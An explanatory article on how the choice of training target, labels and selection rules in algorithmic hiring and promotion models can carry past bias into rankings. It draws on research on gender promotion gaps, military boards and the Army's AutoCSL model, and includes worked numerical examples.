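# How the Training Signal Shapes Who Gets Hired and Promoted by Algorithms

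## How a hiring or promotion model is trained

Hiring and promotion models are computer programs that score job applicants or employees to help an employer decide whom to interview, hire or promote. Many of them predict an outcome for each person. To train such a model, a developer collects records of the employer's employees and past applicants, including the outcome for each (got the job, won a promotion, stayed three years), and a learning program searches the records for patterns that go with that outcome. The employer can then apply the resulting formula to new people.

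A hiring or promotion model can change the mix of people an employer selects even if its code never mentions race, sex or age. This is largely because of the training signal, which is everything used during training to define a good answer. A model trained to find people who resemble those a firm promoted before may produce a very different shortlist from one trained to find people likely to sell a lot, even if both use the same staff files.

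Employers use these tools at several stages. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into sourcing (finding candidates), screening (narrowing a large pool), selection and evaluation. Evaluation covers current employees and includes promotion and dismissal. It matters to hiring because what happens to employees supplies the data for the next hiring model.

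### One employee's record, from file to decision

Dana Ruiz is a fictional analyst at a fictional freight company that wants help choosing its team managers. The figures in this example are also invented.

The developers begin with old files. Ruiz's file from 2022 holds the usual contents of an employee record. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists these as personal details, performance appraisals, promotions, departures and training. The developers extract features, the pieces of information that the model will receive, from the file. In 2022 Ruiz had an average appraisal of 4 out of 5, had completed one course, had never led a project and had worked part-time for twelve months. The developers leave out her sex, age and ethnic origin.

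They also need a target, the quantity the model will predict, and they choose "promoted to team manager within two years". Each person's recorded value for the target is their label. Ruiz's label is 0 because the company had not promoted her by 2024, while a colleague who became a team manager has the label 1. The developers prepare 4,000 files from 2022 this way.

Then comes the fitting. Computer scientists call the method supervised learning, because the program learns from examples that come with the answers attached. Early on, the prediction for Ruiz might be 0.50, an even chance of promotion. Her label is 0, and if the developers measure error as the square of the difference, her record adds 0.25 to the total. The program adjusts the numbers in the formula a little, checks whether the average error over all 4,000 records has fallen, and repeats this until it can make no more progress.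 By then the prediction for Ruiz's old record is 0.22 and her error is about 0.05. In symbols, the program looks for the formula *f* that achieves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where *n* is the number of records, *x<sub>i</sub>* stands for the features of person *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is that person's label and *L* is the measure of error. This is the objective: make the average gap between predicted and recorded labels as small as possible. Nothing in it mentions merit. If the company overlooked capable people in 2022, their labels are 0 all the same, and a high prediction for any of them counts as a mistake.

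Hiring and promotion models involve two programs that people often confuse. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls them the "trainer" and the "screener". The trainer fits a formula to old records with known outcomes. That formula is the screener, which then scores people whose outcomes are not yet known.

In 2026 the company runs its screener on 200 employees who are eligible for a manager's post. One of them is Ruiz, who now has a second course and a project on her record. The screener calculates her score as a simple sum.

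| Feature | Ruiz in 2026 | Coefficient | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for everyone | | | 0.20 |
| Average appraisal, in points above 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Courses completed | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Has led a project | 1 (yes) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Months of part-time work | 12 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Score | | | 0.41 |

Real models tend to have many more features, which often interact, so nobody can lay them out this neatly, but the outline is the same. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, describes hiring tools that gather data on a candidate from several sources, apply weights from a predictive model and produce a single number.

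The freight company's model learned to subtract points for each part-time month because employees with part-time months had won promotion less often in the 2022 files, so the subtraction reduced the average error. Nobody at the company chose this penalty. Those employees may have been less ready to manage a team, or the people who made the decisions may have passed over employees who were ready. The labels and the coefficient would be the same in either case.

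The company sorts the 200 scores and sends the 20 highest to a panel of managers. This is called top-k selection, where *k* is the number of places. The twentieth score is 0.47, so that becomes the cut-off, and Ruiz, who ranks 31st, misses it. With no part-time months in her file, she would have scored 0.53 and reached the panel. Kleinberg and colleagues see a real advantage in being able to test such a change on a screener, since a manager who turned Ruiz down could not reliably say whether it would have altered the decision. Under top-k selection, her chances depend on everyone else's scores as well as her own. If the company had instead fixed the cut-off at 0.40 in advance, she would have passed, along with everyone else who scored above it.

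The panel reads 20 files and promotes five people. Humans make all of these decisions, but the panel never considers the other 180 employees. The company records the five promotions, and the developers use them as labels the next time they train the model.

### Counting who gets through

Discrimination law forbids employers to disadvantage people because of certain protected traits, such as sex, race, age or disability. People who share one of these traits form a protected group. Suppose the 200 eligible employees are 120 men and 80 women, and 6 of the men and 30 of the women have worked part-time. Guessing that a part-time worker is a woman would be right five times out of six. Part-time work is therefore a proxy for sex, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. Such information stays in the data even if the column marked "sex" is deleted. Fabris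 and colleagues give examples from hiring: the names and languages on a CV can indicate a migration background, and the timbre of a voice in a recorded interview can indicate gender.

The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates selected. If the shortlist of 20 holds 15 of 120 men and 5 of 80 women, the rates are 12.5% for men and 6.25% for women. The selection ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 0.50. US guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a warning sign. Replacing two of the men on the shortlist with women would raise the ratio to 0.81. This sensitivity in small groups is one of several limits to the rule.

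A low ratio also does not identify its cause. Kleinberg and colleagues list these possibilities: a screener that uses the protected trait directly, an outcome that puts one group at a disadvantage, a poor set of inputs, a formula that fits badly, or real average differences between groups that arose before anyone applied. Finding out which one applies requires examining the developers' decisions.

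### What the developers decide

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the weak point of any algorithm is the people who build it, particularly their choice of outcome, predictors and training sample. Leaving sex out of the predictors, as the freight company did, does less to prevent discrimination than one might hope. Much depends on four other decisions made in training and approving a model.

Developers choose the target and whose records go into the data. The freight company used staff employed in 2022. This choice is harder for a hiring model, because an employer has no performance records for applicants it turned away. Developers also set the objective and the weights, meaning how much each record's error counts. They might count errors on promoted employees three times because promotions are rare, or give recent years more weight than old ones, and either step will shift the coefficients.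 Finally, they choose an evaluation, the test that a model must pass before anyone uses it. Typically they hold some files back during fitting and check the predictions against those files' labels. In Ruiz's company, the held-back labels come from the same promotion decisions as the rest, so a model that repeats the old pattern will do well on the test.

The target probably needs the most explanation of these decisions, because targets that sound alike can rest on very different evidence. Some record a past human decision, such as whether the company hired or promoted someone. A model trained on these labels learns to predict what the decision-makers would choose. Certain game-based tests for applicants work in a similar way. Fabris and colleagues report that these tests look for similarities between how an applicant plays and how desirable candidates, such as current employees, play, so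 having been chosen before becomes the standard for a good candidate. Any bias in the earlier choices carries over, and promotion records are often biased.

Other targets are human ratings, such as an appraisal score or a manager's view of someone's "potential". Qin and colleagues cite research that uses appraisals to identify high-potential staff. A rating is more directly about the person's work than a promotion, which also depends on whether a post was free. But a rating is still an opinion, usually a line manager's. Fabris and colleagues consider measurement errors that differ between groups most serious in the target variables, because bias in human ratings ends up there.

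The remaining kind is a measured result, such as sales, output or length of service. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of a screener that looks for salespeople likely to bring in the most revenue. These results depend less on opinion, but sales also depend on who was assigned the better territories. Fabris and colleagues point out that groups who face more harassment at work may leave sooner, so a model trained to maximise length of service can mark down new applicants from those groups.

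Ruiz's file shows how far the three labels can diverge. Her label for promotion is 0, her manager rated her potential at 3 out of 5 in 2022, and the routes she planned cost 6% less per shipment than the company average. With the same features, her file would count as a failure in a training set labeled by promotion, as middling in one labeled by manager rating, and as a success in one labeled by shipment cost. Kleinberg and colleagues call algorithms "exceedingly sensitive" to the choice of label.

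### How widely employers use such models

AI is common in hiring but not universal. SHRM, a US professional association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents (1,908 in the report's text, 1,722 in its methodology note), 39% said their HR departments used AI, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. Much of the use in recruiting is for writing job descriptions. The figures are lower for evaluating candidates, which is the use that matters here. In SHRM's breakdown by task, 16% of HR professionals use AI to read applications and rank candidates against the job requirements, and 11% use software that scores the fit between candidates and openings.

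The same SHRM survey found very little use of AI in promotion. Only 3% use it to compare performance data and spot employees who may be ready for advancement, and another 3% use it to assess who could step into key roles. SHRM did not weight its sample, so small differences between these percentages mean nothing, but the gap between 16% and 3% is unlikely to be noise. The share of employees affected may well be larger than the share of HR staff who report using a tool, because large employers are more likely to adopt AI. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR.

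The contrast was starker two years earlier. SHRM's *2024 Talent Trends* (2024) found that 26% of organisations used AI in HR. Of those, 64% used it for recruiting, interviewing or hiring, and 1% used it for promotion decisions. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, because "spotting" someone for promotion is broader than deciding whether to promote them.

*When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) found that New Jersey employers' use of AI in hiring "remains modest". Within the same establishment, use was consistently lower for managerial vacancies than for others, and many promotions are to managerial posts.

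Some estimates are much higher. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US HR employees by a résumé-writing service, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Marketing surveys like this one deserve some suspicion, and "using AI" can mean anything from a trained ranking model to a chatbot that tidies up interview notes.

Official figures are also high, but they measure algorithmic management in general. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* presents a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Software that evaluates workers was present in 90% of US firms, 35% of firms in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. The definition includes tools with no AI. The survey's list of 15 uses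 omits hiring and promotion but includes setting targets, rewarding good performance and keeping leaderboards. Those systems generate records that a later promotion model could use as features or labels. For Europe, Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, cites a study for the European Commission in which a quarter of workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made, a category much wider than promotion.

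The evidence on promotion models is thinner than the evidence on hiring models, partly because few organizations use them. Employee files are also confidential, which makes them hard for researchers to obtain. Qin and colleagues add that many studies that do have such files don't discuss gender or race, so nobody can use those studies to check how a model treats different groups. Much of the direct evidence comes from armed forces, which have documented their promotion boards far better than companies have.

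## What past promotion decisions record

Dana Ruiz's label of 0 in the freight company's promotion data could have several causes. She may not have been ready to manage a team. Her office may have had no vacancy, or she may not have applied for one. Her manager may have left her off the list of candidates, or the panel may have read her file and preferred someone else. The label would be 0 in every case. A label of 1 also depends on more than ability, since it requires a vacancy, an application or a nomination, and a favourable decision.

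If the company wants to find people who are ready to manage, the label is wrong for everyone who was ready but was not promoted. These errors are less troubling when they affect everyone equally. Label bias means that the label differs systematically from the quality it stands for, and that this difference varies between groups. Promotion records have label bias if, say, women who were ready to manage are labeled 0 more often than equally ready men.

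The Persistent's *Women Still Face a ‘Broken Rung’ to Promotion* reports a survey of 124 organisations in the United States and Canada by the consultancy McKinsey and the non-profit LeanIn.org, in which 93 women were promoted to manager in 2025 for every 100 men. To explain that difference, researchers need records of what managers thought of the employees and how the employees did afterwards, which companies seldom release.

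### Ratings and promotions at a retail chain

In *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2025) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. The chain used a nine-box grid, a common tool for planning who will fill senior posts. Managers rate each employee as low, medium or high on both current performance and future potential, which gives nine possible combinations.

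Benson, Li and Shue (2022), an earlier draft of the study, describes how the ratings were made. Direct supervisors assigned them once a year. The performance rating covered past work and was often based on results, such as whether a store manager's departments met their sales targets. The potential rating was a forecast, and managers had little formal guidance on what "potential" meant. Ratings could be adjusted at a district meeting but rarely were, and employees never saw them. When a job opened, the manager responsible for filling it would often ask HR for a list of candidates with strong ratings, so a low rating could keep someone from being considered.

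The published study's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) gives the share of men and women in each box and the percentage in each box who were promoted in a year. The chain reserved the ninth box, low performance with high potential, for new hires, and the study excludes it.

| Performance | Potential | Share of men | Share of women | Men's yearly promotion rate | Women's yearly promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
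| High | High | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |
| Medium | High | 3% | 2% | 21% | 25% |
| High | Medium | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| Medium | Medium | 23% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Low | Medium | 3% | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| High | Low | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Medium | Low | 43% | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| Low | Low | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Potential ratings mattered a great deal for promotion. Top performers with low potential ratings were promoted less often than medium performers with medium potential ratings, and even slightly less often than medium performers with low ones. HR staff sometimes call top performers with low potential ratings "workhorses". This group included 16% of the women and 12% of the men.

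On average, women had higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings. Their yearly promotion rate was 11.0%, against 12.6% for men, so a woman was about 13% less likely than a man to be promoted in a given year. Benson and colleagues used a standard decomposition to estimate how much this gap would shrink if women had the same distribution of ratings as men and each rating counted as much toward promotion as before. Potential ratings accounted for 0.90 points, or 55%, of the 1.64-percentage-point gap. Women's higher performance ratings narrowed the gap by 0.16 points.

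The ratings leave much of the gap in promotion rates unexplained. Among employees with the same ratings on both scales, women's yearly promotion rate was still about one percentage point lower than men's. That difference might come from applications, relocation, the final choice among candidates or something else.

### Checking the forecast against later performance

Lower potential ratings are not in themselves evidence of bias, because the women could have had less potential. But a potential rating is a forecast, and forecasts can be checked. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain for a set of days in April and another set in October, it should rain about equally often in both. Likewise, if managers judged men and women equally accurately, then men and women with the same rating should do equally well later:

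$$E\big[\,Y_{t+1} \mid R_t = r,\ \text{woman}\,\big] \;=\; E\big[\,Y_{t+1} \mid R_t = r,\ \text{man}\,\big]$$

Here *R<sub>t</sub>* is the pair of ratings in one year, *Y<sub>t+1</sub>* is performance a year later and *E* is the average. If the left side is larger, managers had rated women too low relative to the women's later performance.

At the retail chain, women's performance ratings a year later were 0.03 points higher, on the three-point scale, than those of men who had started with the same ratings. This small advantage is equivalent to one woman in thirty finishing a full grade above a comparable man. Managers did not raise their forecasts in response. In the same round of ratings, they scored these women's potential 0.05 points lower than that of the comparable men.

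The test's obvious weakness is that managers also rate later performance. If they rated women's performance generously, to make up for low potential ratings or to keep up morale, women would appear to beat their forecasts. Benson and colleagues doubt this, partly because employees never saw the ratings. They also had sales figures for 1,062 people with nine-box ratings. Relative to the company's centrally set hourly goals, the women in this group sold about 10% more than the men, and they too had higher performance ratings and lower potential ratings. The sales figures are good support for the performance ratings, although they cover a small part of the workforce, whose work is unusually easy to measure.

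The test also covers only people who stayed long enough to receive another rating, so it could mislead if the best men had left. But men with the lowest performance rating left at an annualised rate of 64%, compared with 42% for the whole sample, which should have made the remaining men look better.

The possibility that managers meant something else by "potential" is harder to deal with. They might have been thinking of who could run the company in twenty years, which one more year of ratings cannot settle. The 2022 draft acknowledges this but adds that such a definition would be of little use for routine promotions, such as from assistant department manager to department manager.

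Averages can also hide what happens near the cut-off for promotion. To study these marginal cases, Benson and colleagues used year-to-year changes in the number of openings for some jobs, since marginal candidates move up only when openings are plentiful. If the company held women to a higher standard, marginal women should do better after promotion than marginal men. The estimates are in that direction (0.03 points for women, −0.02 for men), but neither is clearly different from zero. The study's abstract states that women outperformed men at the margin as well as on average, though the evidence for the average is much firmer.

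Even a clear result would not explain why the forecasts were too low. Stereotypes are one possible reason. *Overlooked Leadership Potential* (Player, Randsley de Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports two hiring simulations with 297 participants in total. According to the 2022 draft's summary, participants predicted greater leadership potential for men than for women with otherwise identical résumés.

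Managers also seem to have used potential ratings to keep people who might quit. The chain rated employees on their risk of leaving, and these ratings were fairly accurate. Of those rated high-risk, 35% left within a year, compared with 21% of those rated low-risk. Employees with higher risk ratings also had higher potential ratings. Men had higher risk ratings, but this explains only 12–14% of the gap between men and women in potential ratings. Managers also gave higher potential ratings in units where promoted employees tended to stay under the same manager, which suggests they may have disliked losing good staff. Some employees at this company were therefore probably labeled 1 because they seemed likely to leave, and some were labeled 0 because their manager wanted to keep them.

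The potential ratings still had some predictive value. Employees with a high rating later performed 0.17 points better than employees with a low rating and the same current performance. In a simulation in the 2022 draft, a company that ignored both gender and potential ratings cut the promotion gap from 1.7 to 0.6 percentage points but chose people with slightly lower expected performance. When the researchers instead raised the potential rating of top-performing women by one level, the gap closed and expected performance rose. They do not recommend this as a policy, because managers could lower women's ratings in advance. The results show that a forecast can be both biased and informative, so companies may be tempted to keep using it.

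It is unclear how far these findings apply elsewhere. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesale company and found a different pattern. Men had slightly higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the differences were small to negligible, and the ratings predicted promotion about equally well for both sexes. The gaps also varied with the mix of men and women in a department. The amount of label bias in a company's records may therefore vary by company, and even by department.

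Less of this research examines race, but it suggests a similar pattern. *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards* (Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 2,200 well-performing employees at a Fortune 500 company. Managers there rated minority employees lower on promotion potential than white employees of similar age, education and experience. The rating procedure can also affect the gap. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2020) found that when managers rated new employees without having seen the employees' self-ratings, the race gap in performance ratings disappeared for women of colour but not for men of colour.

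### Aspirations, assignments and hours

A gap in promotions can also arise without any misjudgement by managers if women apply less often or turn down posts that require long hours or a move. The retail data do not record applications or offers, so Benson and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the 2022 draft. They found large gaps remained among employees over 50, who are less likely to have young children at home.

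The gender gap in promotions was much larger when the new job required relocation. Women were 62% less likely than men to take a promotion in another state, and potential ratings explained only 12% of that difference. For promotions within a state, which made up 90% of the total, women were 10% less likely to move up, and potential ratings explained 77% of the difference. The label "promoted" therefore seems to reflect household constraints when the job is in another state, but managers' forecasts when it is in the same state.

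Time away from work explained much less. Women at the chain took only about 0.05 months more leave a year than men. Leave would justify the gap in potential ratings only if managers expected women to take around four extra months. Everyone in the sample worked full-time, so part-time work can't explain the gap, but full-time employees can still work very different hours. The draft cites research by Azmat and Ferrer on young lawyers, in which hours billed and new business brought in explained about half of the gender gap in pay. That result concerns pay, but law firms also have reason to look at billings when they choose partners.

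Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, measured aspirations and assignments directly, using a survey, personnel records from a financial institution and data on more than 10,000 investment projects. Early in their careers, women there were promoted substantially less often than men. The women and men who answered the survey did not differ in their aspirations. The crucial difference was in who got to lead project teams, which counted towards promotion and affected careers for years afterwards.

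The freight company's model adds 0.15 to the score of anyone who has led a project. If managers hand out projects unevenly, part of that increase reflects who was given the opportunity to lead rather than who was better qualified.

Aspirations do differ in some workplaces. Azmat, Cuñat and Henry, also cited in the 2022 draft, found that female lawyers who had faced harassment and discrimination reported lower aspirations. An employer that saw only their applications would correctly read them as showing a lack of interest, but would miss the reason for it. Aspirations are a cause of promotion gaps, but they are unlikely to be independent of how the employer behaves.

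### Removing photographs from military board files

If bias enters when decision-makers learn a candidate's race or sex, hiding that information should change who gets promoted. The US armed forces have tried this on a large scale. Their promotion boards are panels of senior personnel who decide mainly from written files. In 2020 the Defense Department banned photographs from those files, and Congress then passed a law requiring such a ban for promotion boards. Eliezer and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, assessed whether also removing names and pronouns would help.

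The clearest sign of bias in their review is from an Army experiment. Members of a mock board rated the same several hundred files with and without a photograph, and gave slightly higher ratings to candidates of their own race only when the photograph was there. The files were otherwise identical, so nothing else about the candidates could have caused the difference.

Eliezer and colleagues used real promotion records to study what happened when the Air Force dropped a "minority designator" from its files in 2002, when the Navy removed photographs in 2005 and again in 2016, and when the Army removed them in 2020. They compared the change in minority officers' promotion rates with the change for white officers. For Black officers, the estimated effects were drops of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, all well within the range of chance. Some other groups seemed to gain in one service and lose in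 another; Asian officers' rates, for example, rose in the Air Force and fell in the Army. None of the effects on racial and ethnic groups remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The Army's removal of photographs appeared to raise women's promotion rates by about 3 percentage points, and that estimate held after the correction. It disappeared, however, when the researchers modeled the existing trend as a curve instead of a straight line. With only one year of Army data after the change, nobody could tell which trend was right.

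The researchers also found that officers whose names suggested a minority background were promoted less often, but this association was no longer significant after they accounted for the officers' actual race, rank, year, career field and economic background. Information on economic background was missing for about 85% of officers, which weakens this result.

The experiment and the records can be reconciled. Promotion rates for Black Navy officers often changed by one or two percentage points from year to year, so a preference as slight as the mock board's would be hard to find in the records. The files also still contained names and pronouns after the photographs were removed.

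Civilian studies disagree as well. In an analysis of 14,000 orchestra auditions, a screen between the player and the judges improved women's chances of being hired. But three studies in Europe and Australia found that anonymous applications made minority candidates less likely to get an interview or a job. Eliezer and colleagues suggest that the recruiters had been trying to favour minority candidates and could no longer identify them. Hiding a trait may therefore stop either discrimination or an effort to counter it.

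Most of the board members and staff the researchers interviewed thought unfairness was more likely to arise before the board met, in assignments and performance evaluations. They had an interest in defending their own boards, but the structure of the process supports their view. The superiors who write evaluations know the officers personally. A board that cannot see an officer's race or sex still acts on those evaluations, so any bias in them will pass through its decisions into the promotion record.

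### Three differences in one number

The sources of a recorded promotion gap fall into three groups: readiness, opportunity and judgement. Readiness is how well people would do the next job. Opportunity is whether they are considered for promotion, which depends on vacancies, applications, relocation and whether a manager puts them forward. Judgement is whether the decision-makers choose them from among those considered.

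Suppose that the freight company promotes 10 of every 100 men and 8 of every 100 women, and that it only ever promotes people who are ready. For men, 40% are ready, half of those get into the running, and the company picks half of those, which makes 10%. Each of these invented accounts of the women's figure fits the records equally well:

| What differs for women | Ready | Ready women who get into the running | Chosen once in the running | Promoted |
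|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 32% | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| Opportunity | 40% | 40% | 50% | 8% |
| Judgement | 40% | 50% | 40% | 8% |

In practice all three may differ at once, and people at several levels of readiness may win promotion. Let *p<sub>r</sub>* be the share of a group at readiness level *r*, *o<sub>r</sub>* the chance that someone at that level gets into the running, and *j<sub>r</sub>* the chance that the decision-makers then choose that person. With *m* for men and *w* for women, the gap *G* is

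$$G=\underbrace{\sum_r (p^m_r-p^w_r)\,o^m_r\,j^m_r}_{\text{readiness}}+\underbrace{\sum_r p^w_r\,(o^m_r-o^w_r)\,j^m_r}_{\text{opportunity}}+\underbrace{\sum_r p^w_r\,o^w_r\,(j^m_r-j^w_r)}_{\text{judgement}}$$

The three parts always add up to the recorded gap, although their sizes depend somewhat on the order in which one swaps men's figures for women's. If a company wants its label to measure readiness, the opportunity and judgement parts are label bias. A data set of promotions supplies only *G*, because it has just one promotion rate for each group, and many combinations of *p*, *o* and *j* produce those two rates.

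Adding more columns from the employee files is of limited help. Eliezer and colleagues explain that to measure a board's bias directly, they would have needed all the information the board used to judge an officer, and none of that information could itself be a product of the bias. Project leadership fails the second condition if managers assign projects unfairly. Comparing only men and women who have led the same number of projects would then hide the unfairness, but leaving projects out would ignore real experience.

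The parts also affect one another over time. The retail chain often used potential ratings to decide who received scarce training and development, so an employee whose potential was underrated one year could in fact be less ready for promotion a few years later.

Separating the three also requires records of which posts were open, who applied, who received an offer and how people performed afterwards. Benson and colleagues had ratings, pay, job titles and the identity of each employee's manager, but they still had to infer promotions from changes in title and salary. They could not distinguish employees who had turned down a promotion from those who had never been offered one.

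## How a model trained to copy past decisions learns their patterns

A model trained on promotion records cannot separate readiness, opportunity and judgement any better than the company can. If people in certain jobs were promoted more often, the model adds points to candidates who hold them. The effect on women depends on who holds those jobs and how the company turns scores into selections.

### A company with line and support jobs

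A hypothetical company has 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Its line jobs are in the main business, such as running a depot, and its support jobs are in departments such as payroll. 700 men and 300 women hold line jobs, while 300 men and 700 women hold support jobs. Exactly 40% of each of these four groups are ready for promotion, so 400 men and 400 women are ready.

The company's managers recognised readiness perfectly and never promoted anyone who lacked it. But they promoted 60% of ready line staff and only 20% of ready support staff. Within each type of job, ready men and ready women had the same chance of promotion. Overall, the managers promoted 19.2% of men and 12.8% of women, a selection ratio of 0.67.

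The company now trains a model on these records. The model receives readiness and job type but not sex. (A real company has no column for readiness and would have to rely on appraisals and similar evidence.) Among ready line staff, 60% of the labels are 1 and 40% are 0. If the model gives all of them the score *p*, their average squared error is

$$0.6\,(1-p)^2+0.4\,p^2$$

which is smallest when *p* is 0.60. By the same reasoning ready support staff score 0.20, and everyone else scores 0. As a description of what the managers did, these scores are exactly right.

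The company has 320 places to fill, as many as before, and uses top-k selection. All 400 ready line staff rank above all ready support staff, so the line staff take every place. If the company breaks the ties at random, it will on average select 224 men and 96 women.

| | Ready | Promoted by the managers | Selected with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in line jobs | 280 | 168 | 224 |
| Women in line jobs | 120 | 72 | 96 |
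| Men in support jobs | 120 | 24 | 0 |
| Women in support jobs | 280 | 56 | 0 |
| All men | 400 | 192 (19.2%) | 224 (22.4%) |
| All women | 400 | 128 (12.8%) | 96 (9.6%) |
| Selection ratio for women | | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The gap widens because a ranking uses only the order of the scores. Under the managers, ready support staff were a third as likely to be selected as ready line staff, but the managers still selected 80 of them, including 56 women. The ranking puts everyone with a score of 0.20 below everyone with a score of 0.60, and it would do the same if the lower score were 0.59. A partial preference therefore becomes absolute as long as the favoured group can fill all the places. With 600 places, the company would run out of ready line staff and take 200 people from support, and the ratio would recover to 0.76. With 800 places, everyone who was ready would get one and the gap would disappear.

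### Deleting columns

The model never had a sex column to remove, and adding one would not change its scores, because it already has job type and, in these records, ready women and ready men in line jobs had the same chance. The whole gap between men and women comes from job type, which is a proxy for sex because men hold 70% of the line jobs.

The company could delete job type instead. All 800 ready employees would then score 0.40, and a random choice among them would, on average, give 160 places to men and 160 to women. This works so well only because job type is irrelevant to readiness in this example. In practice, someone who has run a depot may be better prepared to run a region, and deleting job type would also remove that information.

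Other columns can also stand in for the deleted one. Suppose that 90% of line staff and 10% of support staff have taken a depot safety course, regardless of sex or readiness. Among ready employees, 56% of those who took the course were promoted, against 24% of those who didn't, so a model without job type ranks the course-takers first. Filling 320 places from them selects about 211 men and 109 women, a ratio of 0.52. That is better than 0.43 but worse than the managers' 0.67. A person reviewing the list of features would be unlikely to see a safety course as information about sex.

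A résumé-scoring tool that Amazon began building in 2014 had this problem. Reuters reported in 2018 that the developers had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's" and to graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out that other terms would have the same effect. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

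### Reweighing the labels

Developers can also leave the features alone and change how much each record counts. In reweighing, a standard method that the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders introduced, each record gets a weight such that sex and promotion are unrelated in the weighted data. For someone of sex *s* with label *y*, the weight is

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

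The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of sex and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that does. In the example, the company promoted 320 of 2,000 people, so with no gap between the sexes it would have promoted 160 men and 160 women.

| | In the records | With no gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted men | 192 | 160 | 0.83 |
| Promoted women | 128 | 160 | 1.25 |
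| Men not promoted | 808 | 840 | 1.04 |
| Women not promoted | 872 | 840 | 0.96 |

Among ready line staff, the 168 promoted men now count as 140 records and the 72 promoted women as 90, totaling 230. The ready line staff who were not promoted count as about 163. The model therefore predicts a promotion probability of 230/393, or about 0.59, for this group. For ready support staff, the same calculation gives 90/406, or about 0.22.

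The scores are slightly closer together, but line staff still rank first and the company still selects 224 men and 96 women. The weights balanced men against women in the data as a whole, but they left the pattern that produced the imbalance: line staff of either sex still won promotion more often than support staff of the same sex. Reweighing might help more in a company with richer records, where the narrower gap between scores could lift some support staff over the cut-off.

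If the developers applied the weights and also gave the model the sex column, ready women in line jobs would score 0.66 and ready men in line jobs 0.55. The company would then select 120 women and 200 men, a ratio of 0.60, which is still below the managers' figure. The scores would also depend directly on sex. If the company instead ranked line and support staff on separate lists with 160 places each, it would select equal numbers of men and women. But it would first have to decide that its managers were wrong to prefer line staff, and it cannot determine that from the promotion records.

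### The Army's command-selection model

US Army officers compete to command battalions, units of several hundred soldiers, at an event called the Command Assessment Program. A board of senior officers used to read every eligible officer's file and decide whom to invite. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* explains how Army Human Resources Command automated this review for the fiscal 2025 selection with AutoCSL, a model trained to copy past decisions.

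The model scores the evaluations that officers receive from their superiors. It uses the senior rater's written narrative of several hundred characters, the box the senior rater ticked, and the box the rater ticked. The Army lets a senior rater give the top box to no more than 49% of officers, which stops raters from praising everyone equally. The developers trained the model on about 300,000 past evaluations. Its scores came within half a point of the human score for 96.4% of evaluations, but DefenseScoop does not give the length of the scale, so it is hard to judge how close that is.

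AutoCSL learned from scores that people had given to evaluations, and the Army used its output to invite officers to compete for command. It was not trained on promotion decisions or used to make them. A promotion model could use the same method, learning from past human judgements of career files and then scoring new files.

The developers kept race, gender and branch (the officer's field, such as infantry or military intelligence) out of the training data, but retained them separately to check the results for bias. Branch still affected the scores. In Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*, Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, the head of Human Resources Command, recalled that one year the invitation algorithm excluded military intelligence officers because of the wording in their evaluation reports. People had to add back more than 30 officers. Rampy did not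 name the model, but the process matches AutoCSL's.

Rampy gave no further details, but the likely explanation is that raters in different branches praise different things in different phrases. A model that learned which phrases went with high scores mostly from some branches may underrate an equally strong report from another branch because its language is unfamiliar. High overall accuracy would not reveal this. If a branch supplied 3% of all evaluations, the model could misjudge every one of them and still be right 97% of the time.

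The number of officers whom people later had to add back fell to fewer than five a year, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Rampy attributed the drop to retraining. The drop is encouraging, but the count includes only omissions that somebody noticed. For the fiscal 2025 list, the branches had a Friday morning to check the model's ranking and nominate anyone it had overlooked, and Army leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions. Neither figure would include an officer who had a strong file but nobody to advocate for them.

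### When an arbitrary pattern becomes a demographic one

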